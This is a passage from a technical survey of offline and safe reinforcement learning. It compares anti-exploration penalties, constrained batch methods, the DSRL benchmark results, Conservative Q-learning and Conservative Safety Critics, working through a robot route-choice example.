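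Anti-exploration is closely related to methods such as BRAC that penalise divergence from the behaviour policy. Its penalties can define a reference policy that gives high probability to actions with low penalties, and the learned policy can then be penalised for its KL divergence from that reference. If every state has an action with no penalty, this method becomes anti-exploration as the weight on the divergence goes to zero and the reference policy becomes correspondingly sharper.

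### Results with a learned penalty

Rezaeifar and colleagues added the penalty to TD3, a standard off-policy algorithm for continuous actions. They first tried *random network distillation*, in which one network learns to predict the output of another network with fixed random weights. The prediction error should be large for unfamiliar inputs, but in their tests it hardly distinguished recorded actions from random ones. They had more success with a variational autoencoder, the kind of model that BCQ uses to propose actions. They used its squared error in reconstructing an action as the penalty, and this error was mostly higher for random, shuffled or noisy actions than for recorded ones.

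The table gives mean scores on D4RL, a standard collection of datasets for offline learning. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert.

| Method | Locomotion, 12 datasets | Hand manipulation, 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-exploration | 50.3 | 42.6 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 52.3 | 40.3 |
| BCQ | 40.4 | 39.6 |
| BEAR | 39.8 | 38.3 |
| Imitation alone | 25.0 | 36.7 |

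Anti-exploration was competitive with the best earlier method, but the differences between the two are small compared with the variation between runs. Its average score on hand manipulation comes mainly from the four expert datasets. On six of the eight datasets that came from human demonstrations or policies imitating them, it scored about zero, as most other methods did. The team tuned the method's settings on the test tasks, as in the BRPO experiments.

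### Better ways to count

A later method, SAC-RND, had more success with the idea behind random network distillation. It uses the same kind of prediction error as a penalty with soft actor-critic and averages 75.4 on the 12 locomotion datasets above, according to scores from its paper reported in *Efficient Anti-exploration via VQVAE and Fuzzy Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The 25-point gap is only a rough comparison because the results come from separate studies, but it suggests that the earlier failure was due to the implementation.

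Another approach, GPC-SAC, divides the space of states and actions into a grid and counts the recorded transitions in each cell. The number of cells grows very quickly with the number of measurements, since 20 measurements with ten intervals each give 10²⁰ cells. Two almost identical states can also fall into different cells.

Chen and colleagues avoid the grid with *vector quantisation*. A neural network compresses each state-action pair and matches the result to the closest vector in each of four lists of 256 learned vectors. The pair becomes a sequence of four labels, and the method counts how often each sequence occurs. The penalty is β ln(t)/√n, where n is the count and t is the training step. Chen and colleagues want the penalty to start high and fall during training, but it falls only if a pair's count rises fast enough. If the count stays the same, the penalty doubles between step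 1,000 and step 1,000,000.

Their method averaged 83.3 over 15 locomotion datasets, compared with 78.5 for GPC-SAC and 82.3 for SAC-RND. The lead over SAC-RND is well within the reported variation. The method beat GPC-SAC on 13 of the 15 datasets and in the largest maze (231.7 against 134.3), but did worse on a hammering task. It also depended on the quality of its counter. In tests on one dataset, training failed with only one or two lists, and also when the team removed a clustering step that keeps all the vectors in use.

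Srinivasan and Knottenbelt (2024), in *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Anti-Exploration*, extended the idea to agents that also learn from simulated experience. Their method, MoMo, learns a model of the environment from the batch and generates new trajectories with it. The model, like the critic, can be wrong, so MoMo ends a trajectory when it strays too far from the data. A separate network gives each state-action pair a certainty M between 0 and 1, and the critic's target includes log M for the next action. A certainty of 0.5 lowers the value by 0.69, and one of 0.01 lowers it by 4.6. MoMo matched or beat recent methods on 17 of 24 datasets.

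All these scores measure reward, so they do not show how often the finished policies would exceed a cost limit.

### Pessimistic value iteration

Pessimistic value iteration, which Jin, Yang and Wang introduced in 2021, is a theoretical counterpart to anti-exploration. It works backwards from the last step of a task, reducing each estimated value by a margin that should be at least as large as the estimate's error. It uses the lower end of a confidence interval, whereas MBIE-EB uses the upper end.

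A single decision shows why this works. If every margin covers the actual error, the chosen action's true value is at least its lower bound. That bound is at least as high as the best action's lower bound, which is at most two margins below the best action's true value. The loss is therefore at most twice the best action's margin. If A is the best route and its margin is 0.2, the robot loses at most 0.4, however little data there is on C. If B is the best route and its margin is 1.0, the robot can lose as much as 2.0.

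With pessimism, the data need to cover only a good policy, whereas Q-learning without pessimism can go wrong if it misestimates the value of any action. In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of high-probability guarantees, Steier (2025) describes exploration and offline pessimism as dual. An exploring agent has to create its own coverage, while an offline learner has to use the coverage in its dataset and protect itself against the gaps. If the data miss states that the target policy needs, reliable improvement is impossible without further assumptions.

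The guarantee fails if a margin is smaller than the error. For a route with no data, the margin must cover the whole range of possible rewards. If the reward for C could be anywhere from 0 to 3, an estimate of 3.0 needs a margin of 3.0. Practical methods tune β, so their penalties are not guaranteed to be valid margins.

### Bonus, penalty and support constraint at the junction

With the weight 1/√(N + 1), the penalty or bonus is about 0.10β for A, 0.45β for B and β for C. The table gives the resulting scores.

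| Rule | A | B | C | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's estimates alone | 1.00 | 1.50 | 3.00 | C |
| Bonus, β = 1 | 1.10 | 1.95 | 4.00 | C |
| Penalty, β = 1 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 2.00 | C |
| Penalty, β = 2 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 1.00 | C |
| Penalty, β = 3 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.00 | A |
| Recorded actions only | 1.00 | 1.50 | excluded | B |

A bonus selects C for every β. A penalty selects C when β is below about 2.2 and A when β is above that. No value of β selects B, because any penalty large enough to reject C also ranks B below A. The support constraint of tabular batch-constrained Q-learning selects B without tuning.

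This result depends on the critic's wrong guess of 3.0. If the guess were 2.0, the penalty would select B for any β between about 0.9 and 1.4. If the guess were 10, the robot would take C until β reached about 10. The result also depends on the formula for the weight. If the constant in the formula were 0.01, as in Bellemare and colleagues' work, instead of 1, C's weight would rise from 1 to 10, and the penalty would select B for β between about 0.16 and 1.25.

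A large enough value error can therefore outweigh a finite penalty, but not a support constraint, which removes unsupported actions before the critic compares values. This advantage is less certain in robots with continuous actions, where the support has to be estimated. The tabular constraint is also more sensitive to chance rewards, since one trip on C with a reward of 3.0 is enough for the constrained policy to choose C. On the same data, a penalty with β = 4 would give C only 0.17, against 0.60 for A.

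Choosing A under the penalty may still be reasonable for an owner who cares more about avoiding wrecks than about reward, because B has been tried on only four trips.

A count-based penalty depends only on how often an action has been tried, so it can be small for an action known to be dangerous. Suppose the record contained 100 trips on C with 50 wrecks and an average reward of 3.0. The owner would know that C is dangerous, but the penalty at β = 3 would shrink from 3.0 to 0.3, and C would easily score highest. A support constraint would also allow C. MICE, a method by Gao and colleagues, instead counts visits to dangerous states.

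Only the bonus gathers the missing data. If C were safe and its true reward were 3.0, a robot restricted to the old record would never learn this. Ten trips on C would almost certainly reveal the danger, since the chance of no wreck is about one in a thousand. The greedy robot with ε = 0.1 that normally takes A would need about 300 trips to take C ten times, whereas a robot with a large bonus could do so almost immediately. Either way, ten trips on C wreck about five robots, so efficient exploration saves time without making each trial safer.

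## Learning under a cost limit from logged data

A support constraint or a count-based penalty may not stop a robot from taking route C, even when the batch shows that C is dangerous. *Offline safe reinforcement learning* therefore adds a cost limit to learning from a batch. Each recorded transition has a cost as well as a reward, and the learned policy's expected total cost must stay below the limit. The agent does not act while it learns, so any violations happen after deployment.

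### A price for each constraint

Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, proposed what they believed was the first method for this problem. It allows several costs, each with its own limit and Lagrange multiplier, and repeats three steps:

1. Learn a policy from the batch that maximises reward minus the weighted costs.
2. Estimate the policy's total costs from the same batch.
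3. Update each multiplier in the usual way, with the estimate in place of the measured cost.

The second step is *off-policy evaluation*, judging a policy from data another policy collected. Le and colleagues introduced a simple version called fitted Q evaluation. It repeatedly fits a cost critic to the target c + γQ_c(s′, π(s′)), where π(s′) is the action the new policy would take in the next state.

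The final result is a mixture of the policies from all rounds. The agent draws one of them at random and follows it, and only the average over draws has to meet the limit. At the junction, a mixture could be "always A" with probability 0.9 and "always C" with probability 0.1, for an average failure rate of exactly 5%. If the owner draws once and keeps the result, there is a 10% chance that the robot always takes C and fails on half its trips. Le and colleagues suggest using the cost estimates to pick a single policy instead.

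They tested the method on a frozen lake of 8 × 8 squares, where the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into a hole. The batch held 5,000 trips by a deliberately imperfect policy. The limit on the chance of falling in was 0.1, about three-quarters of that policy's rate. The learned policy always met the limit in tests and did as well on the main task as an agent trained online without the constraint. In a car-racing game, they limited braking and distance from the centre of the lane to 75% of an unconstrained agent's levels. Policies from the first few rounds exceeded the braking limit, but later ones met both.

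The proof bounds how far the learned policy can exceed each limit, provided that the batch covers every state-action pair that any policy could visit. The bound grows with the ratio of how often some policy could visit a pair to how often that pair appears in the batch. For a policy that always takes C, the ratio at the junction is 100, because the behaviour policy takes C with probability 0.01. The ratio would be infinite if the behaviour policy never took C.

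The 104 recorded trips include no wreck, so nothing in them would lead a cost critic to predict anything but zero, even for C. The multiplier then falls to zero, the robot chooses C because of its estimated reward of 3.0, and fitted Q evaluation estimates the failure rate as 0 when it is actually 50%. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the method to continuous actions and found that it diverged on all three of their robot tasks. They attribute this to large errors in the estimated values of actions outside the data.

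### When the two restrictions conflict

An obvious repair is to keep the policy near the batch as well. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag add a Lagrange multiplier on cost to BCQ, which picks the best of several plausible actions, and to BEAR, which limits the policy's distance from the data. Xu and colleagues object that a policy may be unable to satisfy both of these at once:

expected cost of π ≤ d and D(π, behaviour policy) ≤ ξ

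D is a measure such as the KL divergence, and ξ is a small number.

Suppose the junction data came from the reckless robot that took C on 90% of trips and A on the rest. To fail on at most 5% of trips, the new policy may take C on at most 10%, which puts its KL divergence from the data at 1.76 or more. If ξ is 0.1, the safest permitted policy still takes C on 74% of trips and fails on 37%, so no multiplier can bring the failure rate down to 5%.

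A pure support constraint would allow the robot to take A every time, but BCQ only approximates one. If its generative model copies the reckless data, all ten proposed actions are C on 35% of trips. On those trips the robot has no safe action to choose, so its overall failure rate cannot fall below 17%, however high the multiplier is.

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, BEAR-Lag's two multipliers, one for cost and one for distance, rose alternately until the reward had little influence. BCQ-Lag did better, but its learning curves still zigzagged. Deleting the unsafe trajectories and imitating the rest removes the conflict, but it also discards useful data, because a trajectory that ends in a crash may begin with the fastest safe route in the batch.

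Errors in the cost estimate cause problems even when the restrictions are compatible, because an offline multiplier can respond only to the critic, not to measured cost as it would online. Suppose the limit is 10 and the critic underestimates every cost by 40%. The multiplier settles when the estimate reaches 10, at a true cost of 16.7, and nothing in the batch corrects the error. If the critic instead puts even the safest available policy above 10, the multiplier grows without bound and the agent stops pursuing the task. In *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) consider this the key challenge for methods based on Q-learning. They argue that small biases in a critic rarely matter much in ordinary offline learning but can cause violations or needless caution when there is a cost limit.

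### Constraints Penalized Q-learning

The method of Xu and colleagues, CPQ, drops the explicit distance limit and treats unfamiliar actions as if they were dangerous. It first trains a variational autoencoder on the recorded actions, as BCQ does, but uses it only to recognise unfamiliar actions. Training then repeats three steps:

1. **Raise the cost of unfamiliar actions.** The policy proposes several actions, and the autoencoder compresses each one into a code. If the code is too far from the normal distribution that familiar actions follow, the action counts as unfamiliar. The cost critic minimises its usual squared error minus α times its average estimate for these actions. The weight α adjusts itself to lift that average to 1.5 times the cost limit.
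2. **Pass reward back only through safe actions.** The reward critic's target is r + γ E[ 1(Q_c(s′, a′) ≤ d) Q_r(s′, a′) ]. The term 1(…) is 1 if the estimated cost is within the limit and 0 otherwise, so an unsafe next action contributes nothing.
3. **Improve the policy with the same filter.** The policy maximises the average of 1(Q_c(s, a) ≤ d) Q_r(s, a).

Xu and colleagues first tried combining the altered cost critic with an ordinary multiplier, which worked badly. The first step also inflates the cost of some familiar actions close to the boundary, and a multiplier passes every such error on to the policy. The filter depends only on which side of the limit an action is on. It assumes that rewards are never negative, as in the paper's setting. If every safe action had a negative value, the unsafe actions would rank highest because their value is set to zero.

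With the original junction data, CPQ raises C's estimated cost towards 0.075, above the limit of 0.05, so C's value becomes zero. The robot takes B if the autoencoder classifies B's four trips as familiar, and A otherwise. With the reckless data, C is familiar but its estimated cost is 0.5, so CPQ blocks it and picks A, whereas BCQ picked C.

The team tested CPQ on three simulated robots, using motor torque as the cost and setting a limit of 30. Each batch had 2 million transitions, half from a safe policy and half from an unsafe one that earned more reward. CPQ earned more reward than BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag while meeting the limit. But torque adds to the cost at every step, so these batches contain far more information about cost than a log with a few crashes would.

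Xu and colleagues also prove that the critic's estimate of the policy's cost ends up within the limit, so the true cost is guaranteed to be within the limit only if the critic does not underestimate it.

### Reweighting and imitating the batch

*COptiDICE* (2022) reweights the batch to describe a better policy. It extends OptiDICE, whose objective *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives as

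maximise the batch average of w(s, a) r(s, a) − α f(w(s, a))

The weight w(s, a) is how often the new policy visits a state-action pair, relative to how often the pair appears in the batch. The function f penalises weights that shift the visits too far from the batch, and a further condition keeps the visits consistent with the environment's transitions. COptiDICE adds the cost limit.

The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) treats the problem as sequence prediction, using a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the network learns to predict the recorded action from the last few states and actions, together with the reward and cost collected from each of those states to the end of the trajectory. At deployment, the owner enters a desired reward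 and a cost limit, and the network produces the action that accompanied such values in the data. The owner can change the limit without retraining.

This method can choose a dangerous route because some trips on it happened to end safely. Half of the reckless robot's trips on C ended without a wreck, so their recorded cost is 0. Of all the robot's zero-cost trips, 82% went down C. If the owner asks only for zero cost, a policy that copies the data accurately takes C on 82% of trips and wrecks the robot on 41% of all trips. If the owner also asks for C's high reward, wrecks become even more frequent.

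### The DSRL benchmark in 2023

Liu and colleagues built DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning) to compare these methods. It has 38 tasks: 21 from Safety-Gymnasium, 8 from Bullet-Safety-Gym (a similar suite with shorter episodes), and 9 from the driving simulator MetaDrive. The team trained expert policies under various cost limits and kept more than 75,000 trajectories with a wide spread of rewards and costs.

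Normalised reward runs from 0 for the lowest return observed on a task to 1 for the highest. Normalised cost is the policy's cost divided by the limit, so a value above 1 means the policy exceeded the limit. Liu and colleagues trained each method with three cost limits and three random seeds, ran every finished policy for 20 episodes, and averaged the results. The table gives reward and cost for the 23 tasks in their main comparison. BC-Safe imitates only trajectories that met the limit.

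| Method | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lag | 0.41 / 2.88 | 0.70 / 3.70 | 0.51 / 1.01 | 7 of 23 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.40 / 2.06 | 0.55 / 2.91 | 0.01 / 0.30 | 7 of 23 |
| CPQ | 0.36 / 3.15 | 0.17 / 1.03 | −0.06 / 0.05 | 11 of 23 |
| COptiDICE | 0.23 / 1.54 | 0.44 / 2.86 | 0.55 / 2.22 | 7 of 23 |
| CDT | 0.48 / 1.01 | 0.66 / 1.08 | 0.34 / 0.59 | 13 of 23 |
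| BC-Safe | 0.27 / 0.60 | 0.48 / 0.84 | 0.20 / 1.20 | 19 of 23 |

No method met the limit on every task. CDT had the best balance of reward and cost, but BC-Safe, which has no critic, stayed within the limit most often. CPQ's cost was more than 12 times the limit on a task in which a car has to press buttons, while in MetaDrive it was safe because it hardly drove. Some violations don't show in the averages, since a method can exceed the strictest of the three limits and still average below 1.

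Most methods became safer with more data, and the amount mattered particularly for BCQ-Lag and CPQ. Liu and colleagues also corrupted some of the data by labeling high-cost trajectories as low-cost and high-reward. On the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, this sharply lowered CPQ's reward and raised its cost.

### Newer results on DSRL

The 2023 scores are now mainly of historical interest. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, returned to Le and colleagues' alternation between policy and multiplier but removed the repeated off-policy evaluation, which they consider unstable. Their method, O3SRL, allows only a few multiplier values, usually five between 0 and 5. In each round it picks one value of λ and trains an ordinary offline algorithm, TD3+BC, for ten small updates on the reward

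r − λ ( c − (1 − γ)d )

With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 5, a step without cost gains 0.05λ, and a step with a cost of 1 loses 0.95λ. A bandit algorithm then shifts probability towards the multiplier values that give the policy a low score. When the policy exceeds its cost limit, these are the high values, so the penalty tends to grow. Errors in the critic can still affect O3SRL because the score is estimated from the batch. Its convergence proof covers an average over all rounds, but the experiments used the last policy.

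Chemingui and colleagues tested O3SRL on the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks with a strict cost limit of 5. The competing methods include two other recent ones, CAPS, which switches between several pretrained policies according to the cost limit, and FISOR, which tries to avoid all cost. The mean rewards below include tasks on which the method exceeded the limit.

| Method | Tasks within the limit | Mean reward |
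|---|---|---|
| O3SRL | 8 of 8 | 0.51 |
| CAPS | 6 of 8 | 0.43 |
| FISOR | 6 of 8 | 0.37 |
| CPQ | 5 of 8 | 0.30 |
| CDT | 2 of 8 | 0.61 |
| COptiDICE | 1 of 8 | 0.55 |
| BEAR-Lag | 1 of 8 | 0.46 |

O3SRL's perfect record is for costs averaged over three seeds. On one drone task, its normalised cost was 0.68 with a standard deviation of 1.18. Since costs cannot be negative, one run's cost must have been about twice the limit and the other two almost zero. O3SRL also met a cost limit of 10 on six of seven further tasks from Safety-Gymnasium.

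The results also depend heavily on the maximum multiplier the designer allows. On another drone task, a maximum of 2 led to a cost 13 times the limit, while a maximum of 5 reduced it to 0.23. An owner who could not test the policies would have had no direct evidence that 2 was too low.

Hu and colleagues report stronger results with QPT, which adds a reward critic and a cost critic to a transformer like CDT's. At each step, QPT generates actions for several combinations of target reward and target cost. It rejects actions whose estimated cost is too high and takes the remaining one with the highest estimated reward. With a cost limit of 10, its average cost was within the limit on all 38 tasks. Mean rewards were 0.42 on Safety-Gymnasium, 0.62 on Bullet-Safety-Gym and 0.71 on MetaDrive. On three of the button tasks, though, QPT did nothing useful while staying within the limit, and its reward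 was below zero.

There are two reasons to discount QPT's record. First, when several configurations met the limit in evaluation, Hu and colleagues reported the one with the highest reward, which favours configurations that did well by chance. If five policies each have a true normalised cost of 1.05, above the limit of 1, and the evaluation has a standard error of 0.1, there is an 84% chance that at least one appears to meet the limit. Four of QPT's reported costs are just under the limit, at 0.98 or 0.99. Second, QPT trains its cost critics towards the lower of two estimates, which Xu and colleagues avoided because it tends to underestimate cost.

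The comparison with older methods is also uncertain. Hu and colleagues state that they ran the baselines themselves, but on all four button tasks their figures for BCQ-Lag, CPQ and COptiDICE are identical to those in the 2023 study, which averaged over three cost limits. These figures probably come from that study.

### What a log can certify

DSRL measures cost by running each finished policy in a simulator. Someone who has only logged data must estimate the cost with off-policy evaluation, and errors in that estimate can make an unknown danger look harmless.

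The simplest method, importance weighting, reweights recorded costs the way the recommender method Safe OPG reweights logged rewards. For a policy that always takes B, each of the four recorded trips on B counts 25 times. All four had a cost of 0, so the estimated failure rate is 0. For a policy that always takes C, none of the recorded trips count, and the estimate is again 0. Treating missing costs as 0 makes untried actions look safe, whereas treating missing rewards as 0 made Safe OPG cautious.

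Confidence bounds avoid this mistake, but they can show very few policies to be safe. The record gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 3% on A's failure rate and one of 53% on B's, but none on C's. If both bounds hold, a policy that mixes A and B is guaranteed a failure rate below 5% only if it takes B on at most 4% of trips, which is how often the robot already takes it.

Fitted Q evaluation can use data from many similar states, so it may need fewer trips for each action, but the owner has to trust that the critic generalises correctly. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the error introduced by the critic's functional form generally cannot be estimated, and their guarantee assumes there is none. The theorem gives conditions under which the estimate is good, but the owner cannot check all of them from the log.

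Even an accurate evaluation establishes only the expected recorded cost under the conditions in which the log was made. If someone has labelled dangerous trips as harmless, as in Liu and colleagues' corruption test, an evaluation that uses those labels will repeat the error. Measuring rare harms also requires very large logs. To show with 95% confidence that a policy fails on fewer than one trip in 10,000, the owner would need about 30,000 recorded trips under that policy with no failures.

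## Conservative Safety Critics: overestimating the risk of failure

A cost critic trained on data without any failures will predict that no action leads to failure. An agent that keeps acting will eventually correct this mistake, but it may wreck a robot with each correction. One remedy is to deliberately bias the critic to rate actions that are poorly covered in the data as more dangerous than the data indicate. This technique adapts a method that biases reward estimates downward.

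### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way of learning from a fixed batch that leaves the policy free and changes the critic. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a term to the critic's usual loss:

α × [ average Q over the policy's actions − average Q over the recorded actions ] + ½ × (average squared error)

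Both averages use states from the batch, and the weight α sets the strength of the new term. Minimising this term lowers the value of actions the policy is likely to take and raises the value of actions in the data. The two effects cancel for an action that is equally frequent under the policy and in the data.

If the critic stores a separate value for each state-action pair, each update sets that value to

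usual target − α [ π(a|s) / π_β(a|s) − 1 ]

where π_β(a|s) is how often the batch contains action a in state s. Suppose the junction data contained routes A, B and C in the proportions 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, with average rewards of 1.0, 1.5 and 3.0, and the new policy took A and C half the time each. With α = 0.05, CQL lowers C from 3.0 to 0.55, raises B to 1.55 and raises A to 1.02. The policy's estimated value falls from 2.0 to 0.79. If the batch contained no trip on C at all, the squared error would do nothing to hold C's value up, and the entry in the table would fall without limit.

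Kumar and colleagues prove two guarantees, both of which hold with high probability if α is large enough to cover the sampling error. If the loss contains only the first average, every estimate for a state in the batch lies below the true value. With both averages, only the policy's average value in each state is guaranteed to lie below the true value. Estimates for single actions can be too high, as A's is in the example, but the estimates are less pessimistic overall. The proof requires a smaller α as the data grow. They also prove a safe policy improvement result similar to SPIBB's. They extend the lower bound to some neural networks but leave a rigorous analysis of deep ones to later work.

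To test the bound, they compared predicted and actual values on three datasets for Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot. The table gives the prediction minus the true value, so a negative number means the lower bound held.

| Dataset | CQL | CQL, first average only | BEAR | Lowest of 20 critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and expert data | −43 | −151 | 66 | 24,050 |
| Mixed data | −11 | −23 | 1,399 | 2,470 |
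| Medium data | −7 | −157 | 4 | 885,000 |

Taking the lowest of many estimates is a standard guard against overestimation, but it failed badly here. CQL also learned good policies from data that mixed several behaviours. On a batch of random and expert Hopper runs, it scored 110.5, while none of the methods it was compared with scored above 11.1.

### Reversing the sign

For costs, the dangerous error is an estimate that is too low. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, therefore reversed the sign of the new term and applied it to an agent that learns by acting. Their method, CSC, trains the cost critic Q_c to minimise

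α × [ average Q_c over recorded actions − average Q_c over the policy's actions ] + ½ × (average squared error)

The environment gives only a binary signal, 1 for a catastrophic failure and 0 otherwise, and a failure ends the episode. The expected total cost is therefore the probability of failure, as at the junction, and the designer sets a limit χ on it.

When the estimated risks are stored in a table, the reversed term adds α[π(a|s)/π_β(a|s) − 1] to each one, where π_β now describes the agent's own replay buffer. With the original junction record of 100 trips on A, 4 on B and none on C, current probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, and the paper's α of 0.5, B's estimated risk rises from 0 to 0.02. C's rises until it reaches 1, the highest value that Bharadhwaj and colleagues allow. CSC can therefore mark C as dangerous before the first wreck, which an ordinary cost critic would do only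 by luck.

A's estimate falls slightly, to −0.006, because the policy takes A a little less often than the buffer does. If A failed on 0.6% of trips, its estimate would be about zero. Like CQL, the reversed loss is conservative on average over the policy's actions, but it can understate the risk of a common action. Like discrete BCQ, it also ignores the amount of evidence, so a thousand times as many safe trips on A and B would leave B's estimated risk at 0.02.

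### One round of CSC

The algorithm alternates between acting and learning:

1. **Set the threshold.** From the average number of failures per episode in the previous round, V, CSC computes ε = (1 − γ)(χ − V).
2. **Act through a filter.** The policy proposes an action, and the agent executes it only if Q_c(s, a) ≤ ε. Otherwise, the policy proposes another. In practice, the agent goes through 100 proposals and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk, even if none passes.
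3. **Update the critic and the policy.** The cost critic trains on the reversed loss. The policy then takes a step that raises reward minus weighted cost, using the overestimated costs, within a KL divergence of 0.01 from the previous policy. If repeated shortening can't bring a step inside this limit, the old policy stays.
4. **Update the Lagrange multiplier** on cost, by a small step rather than by CPO's fresh calculation.

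Overestimation therefore acts twice, once through the filter on single actions and once through the policy update.

With γ = 0.99, a limit of χ = 0.05 and a recent failure rate of V = 0.005, the threshold is 0.01 × 0.045 = 0.00045. The factor 1 − γ spreads the unused allowance of 0.045 over a horizon of about 100 steps. The junction robot makes only one decision per trip, but the formula still includes this factor.

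C's true failure probability of 0.5 is more than 1,100 times this threshold. Whether the filter accepts B depends on the overestimate. B's estimated risk of 0.02 is 44 times the threshold, so the filter rejects it and the robot takes A every time. If the policy had proposed B with probability 0.038 instead of 0.04, slightly below B's share of the buffer, B's estimate would have been negative and the filter would have accepted it. Neither outcome reflects what the owner knows. Showing with 95% confidence that B fails on less than 0.045% of trips would take about 6,700 trips without a failure, and even A has only 100 trips.

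The test is also stricter than the theory requires. The proof requires only that an action's cost advantage, its extra risk compared with the policy's average, stay below ε. At the junction, an action with a failure probability of up to 0.00545 would satisfy this. CSC instead compares the action's whole risk with 0.00045, which is about twelve times as strict. SQRL also uses a learned safety critic, but without a deliberate overestimate. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) found that SQRL's critic largely identified the safe states, but the result again depended heavily on the choice of threshold.

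Choosing the best of 100 proposals works well if the critic ranks the actions correctly. The reckless robot, which proposes C nine times in ten, would fail to propose A on only about one trip in 38,000. With BCQ's ten proposals, this happened on 35% of trips. But if the critic wrongly rated C as the safest route, more proposals would make failure more likely. A policy that proposes C once in a hundred times would include it among its 100 proposals on 63% of trips, and the failure rate would rise from 0.5% to 32%.

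### What the three theorems promise

The first theorem bounds the failure probability after every update. With high probability, it is at most

χ + sampling error − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γ ε_c/(1 − γ)²

The last term is CPO's worst-case allowance for a step within the KL limit δ, where ε_c is the largest average cost advantage in any state. The new element is Δ, the average amount by which the critic overestimates the cost advantage. If Δ is large enough to cancel both error terms, the failure probability stays below χ throughout training.

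With the paper's settings of γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the critic can't overestimate risk by as much as the general condition requires. Bharadhwaj and colleagues assume for this condition that ε_c could be as large as 2, so the overestimate Δ has to exceed 28, but the critic's estimates of risk can't exceed 1. If ε_c were 0.05 in practice, a Δ of 0.7 would be enough, but nobody can check ε_c over all states. The theorem therefore explains why overestimation helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the policies in the experiments stay within the limit.

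The guarantee also assumes that every executed action passes the filter. When the recent failure rate exceeds the limit χ, the threshold ε is negative, so no action can pass if its estimated risk is a valid probability. For example, with χ = 0.05 and a recent failure rate of 0.2, ε is −0.0015. The agent then executes the least risky proposal, and the guarantee does not hold while the policy is over its limit. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the cap of 100 proposals breaks the guarantee early in training. Without the cap, a critic that greatly overestimated risk would reject every action, and the agent would stop permanently.

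The second theorem shows that the gap in reward between the current policy and the best one shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T updates, apart from an extra term for the safety constraint. The analysis uses a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each state and action. The extra term is a constant times the average Lagrange multiplier over the T updates, so it vanishes only if that average approaches zero as T grows. The paper argues that the multiplier falls with every update, but this is doubtful because a Lagrange multiplier normally rises while the cost is above the limit. If the multiplier settled at a positive value, the extra term would remain.

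According to the third theorem, the total number of failures in T steps grows no faster than the square root of |S||A|T, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The bound grows only tenfold when the number of steps grows a hundredfold, so failures become rarer as training proceeds. The theorem requires the designer to tighten χ in proportion to 1/√t during training, and the critic must again overestimate by enough to cancel the trust-region term. The bound gives only the rate of growth, so the constant in front could still be large.

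### Five simulated tasks

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested CSC on five simulated tasks. In two of them, a point robot or a car had to reach a goal while avoiding traps, and could spend 25 steps in traps before it died. In two others, a robot arm pushed a block across a table and failed if the block toppled or left a marked area. In the last, a four-legged Laikago robot had to walk without falling, starting from a policy that could already stand still.

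The baselines were TRPO without a constraint, TRPO with a penalty of 10 for each failure, CPO, and a safety critic that used the disagreement among 20 networks in place of CQL's term. Each method ran with four random seeds and episodes of 500 steps. CSC reduced the failure rate during training by up to 50% compared with the earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better reward. CPO and the 20-network critic also eventually reached almost zero failures, but much later than CSC.

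The "up to" figure is the best case, and four seeds are a small sample for failures that become rare. The paper also gives two values for the failure limit in this comparison, 0.03 in one place and 0.05 in another. A more basic uncertainty is how much of the gain came from overestimation. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tried α, which controls the size of the overestimate, at 0.05, 0.5 and 5 and found nearly the same performance each time. If the gain depended on that size, a hundredfold change in α should have affected performance. They did not report a test with α at zero, which would have shown what the filter achieves with an ordinary cost critic.

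### Failures at a limit of zero

Tightening the limit lowered the failure rate in every environment and slowed learning. But even with the limit at χ = 0, agents still failed quite a few times during training. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to errors in the critic's early estimates, and say that an agent trained purely online must fail a few times.

The binary signal makes this unavoidable. Before the first failure, only CQL's term can mark an action as risky. That term has little effect at the start, because the buffer holds only data from the current policy and the policy's actions hardly differ from those in the buffer. Which proposed action looks safest then depends largely on the network's untrained estimates. When a failure does occur, it mainly changes the critic's estimate for the last step. The critic needs further updates, and often further failures, before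 it also assigns high risk to the earlier decision that led to the failure.

CPO has the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (2024) found that CPO and another model-free safe RL method failed many times in the first 100 training episodes.

An agent needs fewer failures to learn from if it receives warnings before it fails. In the car task, Bharadhwaj and colleagues put 1,000 transitions into the replay buffer before training, each labeled by whether the car was in a trap. This reduced failures for all methods, especially CSC. In another test, the critic received a cost for every step in a trap, so it could learn about traps from visits that the car survived. Both remedies require someone to know what the danger looks like, a requirement the binary failure signal was meant to avoid.

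### When caution stops the learning

An agent that overestimates an action's risk avoids the action, so it collects no new data that could lower the estimate. Overestimating the reward does not cause this problem, because the agent tries the action online and corrects the estimate.

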